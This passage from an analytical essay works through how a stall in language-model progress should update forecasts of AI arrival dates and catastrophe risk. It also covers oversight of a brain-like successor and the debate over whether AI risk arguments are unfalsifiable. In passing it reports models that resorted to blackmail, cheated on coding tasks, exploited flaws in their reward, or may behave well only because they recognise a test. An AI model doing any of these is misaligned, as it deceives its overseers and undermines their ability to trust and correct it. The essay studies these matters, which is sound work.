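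The worked example starts with a 52.5% chance of arrival by 2032. If that chance is spread evenly over the six years from 2027, 17.5 points of it fall in 2027 and 2028. Suppose those two years pass without arrival or any sign of a stall. The chance of arrival in the remaining four years is then 0.35/0.825, or 42%. Holding the total fixed would overstate it at 52.5%, and holding each year's chance fixed would understate it at 35%. The chance of arrival in the next year rises from 8.8% to 10.6%, while the chance of arrival by 2100 falls from 90% to 88%.

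The chance for the next year rises because the example, like the desk, spreads most of the probability for language models evenly over a short period. Under Lindy's law, by contrast, the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year falls with every year that passes without one, so a forecaster who uses it for a successor has no reason to think one is "due".

Starting out certain also changes the result. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust he smashes makes the pearl more likely to be in the next one, and no number of failures could make him doubt that it is there. Someone who gives language models a weight of 1 is in the same position.

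An empty drawer rules out one place and makes every other place more likely, whereas a stall lowers the chance of arrival through language models in all the years when it might have happened. Suppose that after the fourth drawer a colleague reports seeing the assistant carry some letters out of the office, and that such a report is six times as likely if the letter is outside the desk as if it is inside. The odds that the letter is in the desk fall from 2:1 to 1:3. The chance for the desk is now 25%, and the chance for the fifth drawer is about 6%. Like a stall, the report lowers the chances of all the remaining options it bears on, which here are the unopened drawers.

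### The worked example after a stall

When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 new students got the numbers right. None of the 54 then solved the bus problem, which works the same way. A forecaster who understands the desk problem should therefore still write out the calculation for her own forecast, which is easier if she counts cases.

In 100 possible futures, as she saw them at the end of 2026, language models reach arrival first in 60, a successor does in 30, and neither does before 2100 in 10. If a clear stall would occur in 10% of the first group and 60% of the other two, the likelihood ratio is 6. This is lower than the 11 estimated for the strict written criterion, which allows for a somewhat looser judgement.

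A stall occurs in 6 of the 60 futures, 18 of the 30 and 6 of the 10. Once she has seen one, she knows she is in one of those 30 futures. The weights become 6/30, 18/30 and 6/30, which are 0.2 for the current approach, 0.6 for a successor and 0.2 for neither. With the dates and the risk given arrival unchanged:

- arrival by 2032 is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25, so the near-term risk falls from 0.105 to 0.05
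- arrival by 2100 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the century risk falls from 0.18 to 0.16

The next table repeats the calculation for evidence of different strengths. The weak evidence has a probability of 0.3 if language models would succeed and 0.6 if they wouldn't.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Current approach | Successor | Neither | Near-term risk | Century risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.18 |
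| A widely reported disappointment | 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.094 | 0.176 |
| Weak evidence of a stall | 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.081 | 0.171 |
| A clear stall | 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| The written criterion is met | 11 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.039 | 0.156 |
| Proof that language models can't do it | No limit | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.15 |

In every row, three quarters of the weight that language models lose goes to the successor, so the century risk falls only a little. The other quarter goes to futures where neither route succeeds. This split assumes that a stall is equally likely in both kinds of future, and she might disagree. If language models and every alternative would fail because general intelligence is very hard to build, a stall might be more likely in the futures where neither route succeeds. Raising the probability of a stall in those futures from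 0.6 to 0.9 gives weights of 0.18 for language models, 0.55 for the successor and 0.27 for neither, and a century risk of 0.145.

The near-term figure of 0.05 is slightly too high for someone who observes the stall at the end of 2028, because it uses the dates from 2026 and two of the six years up to 2032 have passed. If language models will still be first, their chance of arriving by 2032 is now 0.73 instead of 0.8. If the successor will be first, its chance is 0.11 instead of 0.15. The near-term risk is then 0.042. The chance of arrival in the next year is 5.2%, half of what it would have been if the two years had been uneventful.

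If language models stall for two years but eventually succeed, they will probably also arrive later than she first thought. Halving their 0.73 to account for this delay brings the near-term risk down to 0.027. Neither correction changes the century risk, because the delayed models still arrive before 2100.

### When a stall raises the century's risk

These calculations treat both routes as equally dangerous. If the risk given arrival stays at 0.2 for language models but is *h* for the successor, the century risk is 0.12 + 0.3*h* before the clear stall and 0.04 + 0.6*h* after it. The stall therefore raises this estimate when *h* is above 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27.

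| Successor's risk given arrival | Century risk before | Century risk after | Near-term risk before | Near-term risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.064 |

The near-term risk falls in every row. It would fall even if a successor were certain to cause a catastrophe, because a successor is so unlikely to arrive by 2032. After a stall, someone whose estimates match the last row should therefore be less worried about the next few years but more worried about the century as a whole.

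The threshold of 0.27 doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is. If language models fail, a successor has a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, so a stall replaces some probability of a language-model arrival with three quarters as much probability of a successor. The century's risk therefore rises only if *h*, the risk from the successor, exceeds 0.2/0.75. A forecaster with other numbers can find the threshold by dividing her risk for language models by her chance that a successor arrives if they fail. If she keeps the 0.2 risk but uses Davidson's central estimate of 20% for that chance, the threshold is 1, so a stall can't raise the century's risk. A stall also can't raise it for a forecaster who keeps the example's dates but puts the risk from language models above 0.75.

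At the other extreme, *A Bear Case* predicted in March 2025 that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within a year of it. If that means a risk of 0.9 from the new approach, a stall postpones the danger but raises the century risk from 0.39 to 0.58.

### A sudden and less controllable takeoff

Byrnes has made the fullest case that a successor would be more dangerous, and much of it concerns speed. He expects a brain-like algorithm to need no more than about thirty person-years of research to get from its first impressive result to superintelligence. He says *AI 2027* puts the equivalent work for language models at millions of person-years.

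His reason is that the two kinds of system run into difficulty at different stages. A language model becomes useful quickly by copying people, then has trouble going beyond them. A system that learns from scratch has trouble reaching the level of a skilled person but soon passes it, as the game program AlphaZero did after learning only by playing against itself. The new approach would attract little attention until it did something that language models couldn't.

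If so, a successor might reach superintelligence before anyone had sold a product based on it. Companies would have no experience of how weaker versions misbehave, and governments would get few of the warnings that Carlsmith expects from weak systems. Byrnes also thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once people knew how. Rules that rely on monitoring a few giant data centres would then do little good.

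Greenblatt replied that a worse version would come first. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. He also pointed out that programs took years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. He estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best player's. That factor is small by AI standards, but developers would still have to find the extra computing power or improve the algorithm.

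Another reader argued that evolution works in small steps and keeps only those that help, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations, perhaps twenty, each useful without the later ones. Researchers who found some of them would then already have a partly capable AI. A third reader answered that people copying a finished design needn't follow the order in which it developed. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

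Byrnes accepts that partial versions would exist and improve. He thinks they would go unnoticed because language models could already do everything those versions could do. This argument is weaker after a stall, when companies and investors would search hard for alternatives and test even unimpressive ones. A stall therefore makes an unnoticed breakthrough somewhat less likely, though the extra attention could shorten the time between the first promising result and a dangerous system.

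Spare computing power is another reason to expect a fast takeoff. A stall would leave behind the data centres that companies had built for language models, and a successor could use all of them from the start. Byrnes expects enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs at human level and human speed. That would weaken the hardware obstacles on Carlsmith's list.

Some readers doubted that existing hardware would suit a brain-like algorithm. One estimated that a copy of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes even at one byte each, far more than a graphics card can hold. Others suspected that a very different algorithm would need a new kind of chip, or faster links between chips. If they are right, the takeoff would be slower, and governments could more easily see who could attempt it. The worries about training that needs little compute and about idle data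 centres also apply to different cases. Spare data centres matter mainly for running copies if training needs only one card, and few groups can do the training if it needs a data centre.

### Overseeing a mind that doesn't think in words

Developers can monitor today's reasoning models partly by reading the text in which the models work through a problem. This text is an imperfect guide to what a model is doing, but it is an easy and useful check, and a brain-like system might not produce it.

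In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes discusses a related problem, which is that such a system would keep learning after its release. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a new company, and a weaker AI has to check one in every thousand of its decisions. The weaker AI can't judge any of them in isolation, because each depends on what the first AI has learned. Byrnes thinks that checking this small sample would take almost as much work as redoing the whole project. The checker would also have to learn the same new ideas, and he expects this to change its motives until its developers could no longer trust it.

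In the discussion under the essay, Greenblatt agreed that aligning brain-like systems could be very different from aligning language models, but he expected many or most of his field's methods to work on both. He named training on human ratings, interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), and control (measures meant to stop an AI from doing damage even if it has harmful goals).

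Byrnes had already given his reasons for doubting the first of these. Ratings work in a language model because they only nudge it towards some of the behaviour it has copied from people, and developers limit how far the ratings can push it. Without that limit, the model finds flaws in the rating system and produces high-scoring nonsense. A brain-like AI would have no copied behaviour to choose from, so reward would have to shape everything it did. A powerful learner that found a flaw in its reward would also be more likely to produce an effective plan than nonsense.

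This seems a good objection to relying on ratings, but it barely applies to the other two methods. Control should carry over best because it doesn't depend on the AI meaning well, although it would lose any benefit it now gets from readable reasoning. On balance, the loss of readable reasoning and the addition of continual learning are reasons to assign a higher risk to the successor than to a language model trained as in 2025.

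The threshold depends on how much more dangerous the successor would be than the language models that reach arrival, which won't be like those of 2025. Byrnes expects that by then reinforcement learning will have replaced much of the imitation that makes current models safe, and that developers will have found a way for models to keep learning. He adds that such models would probably go on to invent the more dangerous kind of AI themselves. This helps explain why he wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he would be only "slightly less concerned" if language models were enough. In the worked example, the successor has to be a third more dangerous than language models before a stall raises the century's risk. A forecaster who agrees with Byrnes that the successor would be more dangerous may still find the difference too small to reach that threshold.

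### What the extra years could buy

The best reason to expect a lower risk from the successor is that researchers would have more time to reduce the danger. In the worked example, the median arrival date is late 2030 if language models get there first and around 2046 if a successor does. Sixteen years is long enough for researchers to solve problems they couldn't have solved by 2030. If that work removed a quarter of the danger, a successor's risk would fall from 0.35 to 0.26, just below the threshold.

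Byrnes wants AGI to come later for this reason, and he isn't entirely pessimistic about what the extra time could achieve. He disagrees with Yudkowsky's comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Evolution could shape people's behaviour only indirectly, by giving them drives such as hunger, which then shaped what each person learned to want. The programmers of a brain-like AI would write its drives themselves. Byrnes estimates that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and researchers can look for this equivalent code by studying the brain before anyone builds such an AI. One of his readers concluded hopefully that developers could make brilliant AIs that are kind for the same reason some people are.

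But nobody yet knows what to write in those lines, as Byrnes admits. He estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety expected language models to lead to superintelligence. If most of them spent the extra years on problems specific to language models, they would waste much of that time. A stall might prompt them to change subject, or it might persuade their funders that the danger had passed.

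Stalled language models would still be useful to the researchers who remained. In June 2025, Byrnes considered them basically safe but not competent enough to make a huge difference in supervising more powerful AI. They have improved greatly since then, and models that stalled in 2028 would be better still. But they could help with experiments and code for both safety and capabilities research, so they might make the successor arrive sooner as well as make it safer.

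A forecaster can divide her probability among several kinds of successor. Greenblatt gives a brain-like AI less than half the probability even if the successor is very different from language models. Suppose the forecaster gives it 40%, with a risk of 0.4. She gives another 40% to a system that combines language models with something new, with a risk of 0.2, and the last 20% to something easier to control, with a risk of 0.1. The average risk is 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.26, which makes the century risk 0.198 before the stall and 0.196 after it. These inputs are guesses, but they show how easily the reasons to think a stall raises the risk and the reasons to think it lowers the risk can cancel out. Without a firm view about the successor, she has little basis for saying whether a stall makes the century safer.

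### How a stall would change the successor's dates

A stall could speed up work on a successor by redirecting people towards it, or delay that work by scaring off investors. Scott Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion" before scaling resumes. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that leading companies already have proposals for new paradigms but won't risk them while language models still improve with more computing power.

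Continual learning is one proposal that companies might take up after a stall. One of Alexander's readers suggested that they neglect it for commercial reasons. They replace their models every couple of months, and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version. If new versions stopped being much better, a model that kept what it learned would be a more attractive product.

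The best precedent for Alexander's claim is the switch from pretraining to reasoning models in 2024, which happened without a visible pause. But that change stayed within the current approach, and a two-year stall means that changes of that size have already failed. The stall is also evidence against a quick replacement, because companies that could find one in a few months would probably have done so. Suppose a forecaster initially gives Alexander a 50% chance of being right. She thinks a replacement has an 80% chance of appearing within the two years if he is right, and a 10% chance if he is wrong. If none appears, her probability that he is right falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 18%.

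A slower version of the same effect is more plausible. Byrnes thinks that work on scaling competes with work on algorithms, so reducing the first speeds up the second. He also believes that world-transforming AI needs no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and possibly much less, so the successor he expects needs only better algorithms. One of his readers quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who accused OpenAI of setting back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing research and had started a wave of excitement that left little room for anything except language models. If he is right, a stall would return some attention to other approaches.

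The forecaster has to avoid counting this effect twice. She estimated the successor's dates on the assumption that language models don't arrive first. In many such futures people notice the failure and change direction, so her probability of 0.15 for 2032 should already account for that. She should change it only if the stall comes earlier, or is more obvious, than she had assumed.

Lost funding, by contrast, pushes the dates back. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some idea of how far, using a simple model of METR's time horizon. In the model, progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms requires computing power for experiments. So if the growth of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. In one illustrative scenario, AI that can succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrives in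 2033 instead of 2029. Language models have since improved faster than the trend behind those dates, but the size of the delay is still informative.

The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development enough to make progress without more hardware, which is more plausible in a stall than in 2026. The model is also about language models. A successor that needed many large experiments would face a similar delay. But Byrnes expects the important work to come from researchers who test small models and publish the results, and they could continue with far less money as long as someone paid their salaries.

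The table applies these possibilities to the worked example after a clear stall at the end of 2028. "Twice the pace" means each later year brings as much progress towards a successor as two years on the original schedule. In the first row, the successor's dates are two and a half years later than the original dates for language models. The other inputs stay the same.

| After the stall | Successor by 2032 | Successor by 2040 | Near-term risk | Risk from arrivals by 2040 |
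|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling resumes within months | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| Researchers switch: twice the pace | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.068 | 0.107 |
| No change | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| Funding falls: half the pace | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.044 | 0.067 |

Before the stall, the risk from arrivals by 2040 was 0.147. If Alexander is right, the stall hardly changes that risk and reduces only the risk from the next few years. In the other rows, the risk from arrivals by 2040 falls by 27% to 54%.

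If she gives the four rows probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the successor's chance of arriving by 2032 rises to about 0.25, and the near-term risk becomes 0.062, above the example's 0.05. The corrections for lost time and for slower language models lowered the risk to between 0.027 and 0.042. These estimates fall on both sides of 0.05, so it is still a reasonable central figure.

Whether lost funding comes back matters most to the risk over the century. A slump that halved the pace for ten years would delay the successor by five years and lower the century risk only from 0.16 to 0.155. If the pace stayed at half for the rest of the century, a third of the successors expected by 2100 in the example would not arrive by then, and the risk would fall to 0.12.

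## Deciding whether a missed date counts against the risk argument

In the worked example, a clear stall halves the near-term risk but lowers the century risk only from 0.18 to 0.16. Someone who distrusts the risk argument may find this too convenient. The forecaster expected advanced AI by about 2030, it didn't come, and she is still almost as worried about the century. If she can respond the same way to missed dates in 2040 and 2050, a skeptic can fairly ask whether anything would change her mind.

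### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it applies only to future superintelligence. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares expected neither language models to arrive nor such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly, but said afterwards that their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along.

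Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could also discount the friendliness of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

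Missed dates make the charge more serious, because outsiders can check a date more easily than any other part of a forecast. If believers give up the date and keep the argument after every miss, checking the dates doesn't test the argument.

One commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that many risk arguments have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce it in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. In a line-by-line rebuttal, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying.

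These replies explain why good behaviour today is weak evidence of safety, but they provide no evidence of danger. A theory that predicts the same observations as its rival until the end may still be true, but observations before then can't make anyone more confident in it, so any confidence has to come from the reasoning alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat some current AI behaviour as evidence for their theory. Their book's online appendix lists six examples that they say the theory predicts, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues object that such vices are human rather than alien. Whoever is right, anyone who counts the examples in favour of the theory must accept that their absence would have counted against it. Suppose the chance of catching a model at blackmail was 30% if the theory is true and 10% if it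 is false. Catching one would then triple the odds on the theory, and catching none would cut them by about a fifth.

### How much a missed date should count

A missed date counts against an argument only to the extent that the argument made disaster by that date likely. If the argument implies a probability *d* of disaster by some date, and the rival view implies a probability of zero, then reaching the date without one multiplies the argument's odds against the rival view by 1 − *d*.

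In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander discusses warnings that sending Ukraine new kinds of American weapons might lead Vladimir Putin to escalate, perhaps to nuclear weapons. Several new weapons arrived without a nuclear attack, and critics said this had proved the warnings wrong. Alexander starts with two equally likely theories, one in which each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear attack and one in which the chance is zero. Under the first theory, the chance of sending three new weapons without an attack is 0.98³, or 94%, so that outcome lowers the theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%.

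The table extends his calculation to theories that imply a larger danger, each starting at 50% against a rival that implies none.

| Chance of disaster at each step | Probability of the theory after one safe step | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.8% | Less than 0.001% |

Safe steps still count as evidence against the 2% theory, and fifty of them would lower its probability to 27%. The probability falls slowly because the theory never implied that disaster was likely at any particular step.

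Alexander compares warnings about AI to a doctor's warnings about an experimental drug. The doctor says 100 mg might be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, stops listening, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. Critics of a California AI safety bill had argued that people once worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and that both proved safe. Alexander answers that AI must become dangerous at some level of capability, so it makes sense to check each new level.

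The drug comparison shows that danger can be rising even if every step so far has been safe, but it assumes that the danger does rise. Pharmacologists know from other drugs that every drug is toxic at some dose. Barnett and colleagues deny the equivalent claim about AI because they think models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. It is hard to dispute that AI will eventually be powerful enough to do great harm, but it could still be obedient.

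In the worked example, the risk given arrival is 0.2. Suppose this is an average of two possibilities, each with a probability of 50%. Either the risk argument is sound and the risk is 0.4, or it is unsound and the risk is zero. What the forecaster should think at the end of 2032 depends on why no catastrophe has happened:

- If AI hasn't arrived, nothing changes. The chance of arrival by then was 52.5% whether or not the argument was sound, so she should still put the risk at 0.2.
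- If AI has arrived and enough time has passed to show that it was harmless, the probability that the argument is sound falls to 37.5%. The risk from later systems of the same kind falls to 0.15.

If she held a version of the argument in which arrival was 95% likely to end in catastrophe, a safe arrival would lower her probability that the argument is right from 50% to about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is therefore easy to refute in principle, but if they are right, nobody will survive the test.

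### The date model, the forecaster and the argument

If AI doesn't arrive by the forecast date, that mostly counts against the model used to predict the date. A flaw in that model is not evidence about what AI would do after it arrived.

A missed date can also be evidence about the forecaster's judgement. Few people check every premise of the risk argument themselves. Most rely partly on the person who persuaded them, who often supplied the dates as well. Someone who was confidently wrong about a date may be careless or drawn to alarming conclusions, and either fault could have affected the risk argument too.

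Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that her adviser has good judgement. She would put the risk given arrival at 26% if he does and 6% if he doesn't, so her overall estimate is 20%. He told her that arrival by a certain date was 80% likely, and the date has passed. When people with good judgement say 80%, they are wrong 20% of the time. Suppose people with poor judgement are wrong 60% of the time. Her probability that his judgement is good should fall from 70% to 44%, and her estimate of the risk given arrival should fall from 20% to about 15%.

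This is a legitimate but limited reason to lower the risk estimate. However many dates the adviser misses, her estimate can't fall below 0.06, which is what she would believe without trusting him. Someone who has examined the premises closely would lower their estimate by less. Misses by several advisers who extrapolated the same trend should count as little more than one miss. Likewise, sceptics who announced in 2024 or 2025 that language models had stalled should lose some credibility when they say that AI will be safe.

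Commenters under the essay also argued about motives. One distrusted the essay because Mechanize aims to automate all valuable work. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would lose its donors if it stopped warning of extinction. Barnett wrote that he had been publicly sceptical since at least 2023, before he intended to start an AI company, and that people's social circles influence their views far more than money does. Motives may justify some distrust from the start, but a missed date doesn't add any evidence about them.

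A missed date counts directly against the risk argument when the date came from one of the argument's premises. Suppose someone thinks AI will be dangerous because it will make itself vastly more capable within months of matching human researchers. If AI matches them and five years pass without such a gain, that premise was wrong.

### Szilard and the missing element

According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street in September 1933 when he realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible if some element released more than one neutron whenever it absorbed one. An atomic bomb might then be possible too. He suspected beryllium but had no evidence that any element behaved this way.

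Five years later Szilard was experimenting with indium and found that neutrons didn't split it. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that he then abandoned the idea of a chain reaction and the search for an element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in uranium. Szilard heard about it in January and saw immediately that the fragments should give off neutrons. He cancelled his letter by telegram on 26 January, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons.

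Szilard had set no deadline, so this was a failed search rather than a missed date. Each failure ruled out one element and made it slightly less likely that any element would work. The failures didn't affect the conditional claim that a suitable element could sustain a chain reaction, which is why he could change his mind so quickly when one was found. If progress in language models stalled, that would likewise count against one way of building advanced AI, but not against the claim that such AI would be dangerous.

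People remember Szilard because he turned out to be right, and they have forgotten many others who held on to ideas that no discovery ever supported. His success was uncertain even after the discovery of fission, when Enrico Fermi thought there was only about a 10% chance that fission released neutrons and made a chain reaction possible. The case shows that an argument can still be sound after a search fails, but not how often this happens. Szilard's conditional claim was also simple physics, whereas several of Carlsmith's premises about AI are only slightly more likely than not to be true.

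### The Parkfield earthquake

The Parkfield forecast gave both a date and a probability, so it allows a more exact test of the rule. Moderate earthquakes had struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast the next one for around the start of 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come within 5.2 years of that date. According to USGS's *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the national review council had approved. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004.

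The window was narrow because Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake when they fitted a line to the dates. It had come about ten years early, and they assumed it was an exception triggered by a smaller shock. Their model allowed an occasional early earthquake but no late ones. If they had used all five intervals, which range from 12 to 32 years, a standard calculation would have given a margin of about 22 years instead of 5.2, and the window would have included 2004.

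Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* compares the forecast with the simpler theory that earthquakes strike Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average. Under the random theory, the chance of an earthquake in any ten years is 37%. The miss therefore had a 5% chance under Bakun and Lindh's model and a 63% chance under the random theory, a likelihood ratio of about 13 against the model. Someone who had given the two even odds should now give the model a probability of about 7%. Jackson thought that a failure supported only weak conclusions, but by his own figures this one seems to have been fairly strong evidence. He also reports that most of the scientists involved responded by changing the model's parameters rather than giving up the theory behind it.

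Seismologists disagreed about what the 2004 earthquake showed. CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic monitoring network, says that the earthquake was similar in magnitude to the earlier ones and broke the same section of the fault, though in the opposite direction from the last three. It concedes that the date was wrong, but adds that the earthquake wasn't late under newer models, which allow more irregular intervals. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reply that such an earthquake was also fairly likely under the random theory. They complain that the newer models have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to falsify.

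Their criticism seems right. The earthquake supported the general claim that this part of the fault keeps breaking, but not the theory that it breaks on a regular cycle. An AI forecaster could make a similar mistake if advanced AI arrived ten years after her date. Its arrival would show that people can build it, not that it is hard to control. If she widens her range of dates after every miss, she should also claim less credit when AI arrives within that range.

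### Ehrlich's famines

The missed date did count against the argument in the famine forecasts of Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* began by declaring the battle to feed humanity over. It forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Later editions changed this to the 1980s, according to Cambridge Blog (2017), but the predicted starvation did not happen in either decade.

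Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile article published after Ehrlich's death, objects that the New York Times obituary called his forecasts "premature", and reports that the death rate from famine had fallen by 99% by the 2010s. "Premature" would be fair if the cause of the disaster were still building up and only the timing had been wrong. But Ehrlich's dates came from the mechanism itself. He thought population was outgrowing the food supply, above all in India, where he expected farming to fall behind (The Breakthrough Institute, *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*). He also wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". Because his argument made mass starvation in the 1970s almost certain, it is hard to defend now that the decade has passed without it.

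The mechanism was incomplete because it didn't fully account for the green revolution, in which farmers adopted high-yielding crops along with more fertiliser and irrigation. According to a summary on PaperBackSwap, a weak source, Ehrlich conceded this but partly credited falling birth rates, which his book had called for, with avoiding famine. Heeding a warning can prevent a disaster, but he had written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, which left no room for that defence.

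Some people held to the argument long after its dates had passed. *A long fuse*, published in The Conversation for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Population Bomb*, has the words "still ticking" in its full title. Population growth may well cause other kinds of damage, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence.

A forecaster can apply the same test to her own argument by asking whether the supposed cause of the disaster was still growing when the date passed. In Ehrlich's case it wasn't, because food production grew faster than population. AI capabilities have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. But the risk argument also requires capable AI to be hard to control, and the date it arrives isn't evidence about that.

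### Tests that don't depend on a date

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's mature preferences are "practically impossible to predict" from its training. Barnett and colleagues think training is a good guide to those preferences, just as a person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They reject the comparison with evolution because evolution could shape brains only through a small genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. A commenter replied that developers choose a simple scoring rule and a procedure for applying it, which would easily fit into DNA, rather than choosing the connections one by one.

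Experiments would be more informative than either analogy. Before training a model, its developers could write down how it will behave in kinds of situations the training won't cover, and outsiders could then create those situations. It would count against the risk argument if the developers kept predicting correctly as models became more capable, and in favour of it if the models kept surprising them.

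The two sides also disagree about whether fixes will keep working as AI gets stronger. Barnett and colleagues say that companies make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. They expect this to continue because they think AI will pass through a long middle stage, in which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method tested on AI too weak to overpower people has to work the first time it is used on AI strong enough to do so.

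A forecaster can measure part of this by counting how many repairs still work in a much more capable model without anyone redoing them. Suppose she expects half to last if the risk argument is sound and 80% if it isn't. If eight out of ten last, the likelihood ratio is about 7 to 1 against the argument. The probability that the argument is sound falls from 50% to 13%, and the risk given arrival falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If only five last, the ratio is about 9 to 1 in the argument's favour, and the risk rises to 0.36. These figures assume the ten repairs are independent, and the evidence would be weaker if several lasted or failed for the same reason.

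Models may behave well in either test because they recognise it as a test. S.K. thinks leading models can probably recognise tests, and doubts that they would attempt a takeover unless they knew it could succeed. Good behaviour is therefore more informative when a model has a convincing opportunity to misbehave. It would also be more informative in a reinforcement learner that had never imitated people, and that evidence would still be useful if progress in language models stalled.

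Jackson recommends that earthquake forecasters specify their hypotheses fully in advance and adjust nothing during the test. An AI forecaster can do the same by writing down how likely each possible result would be if the risk argument were sound, and how likely if it weren't. If the two probabilities are equal for every result she can think of, the charge of unfalsifiability applies to her version of the argument. She may still believe it, but she can't cite the behaviour of any existing AI as evidence for it.

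## Reporting the forecast and choosing what to do

A forecaster can estimate the danger and the dates separately and still merge them by publishing a single number. Readers who see only a year will take it for the whole forecast, and many will drop the risk argument when that year passes.

### Four numbers and what would change them

A split forecast gives four figures, each with the evidence that would change it. For the worked example they are:

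| Figure | Estimate | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given arrival | 20% | Tests of whether AI stays controllable as it gets stronger. If eight out of ten safety repairs still worked in a much more capable model, it would fall to 5%. |
| Route weights | 60% language models, 30% a successor, 10% neither before 2100 | A stall by the written criterion, or steady gains in the abilities that language models lack. |
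| Near-term risk, to 2032 | 10.5% | Anything that moves the dates. A clear stall would halve it. |
| Century risk, to 2100 | 18% | Mainly a change in the risk given arrival. A clear stall would lower it only to 16%. |

The forecaster should also say which milestone she is forecasting and whether her dates assume development at full speed, and she should give a range rather than a single year. In the example, the chance of arrival reaches 25% in late 2029, 50% in autumn 2032 and 75% only in 2046.

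In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) warns that when experts name a year, they may mean a median, but most people hear a deadline. One of his readers suggested giving the dates by which the forecast puts the chance of arrival at 25%, 50% and 75%. Another reader thought three numbers would confuse most of his friends. For them, Ord suggested saying that forecasters can't rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The worked example could be put just as plainly: "AI this capable could well arrive by 2030 and probably will by 2040. Whenever it comes, there is about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe."

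A headline can obscure which date a forecaster has revised. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner ran a story about Daniel Kokotajlo under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The headline links his revision to the end of humanity, but according to the story's first sentence, he had changed his mind about when AI would write code by itself.

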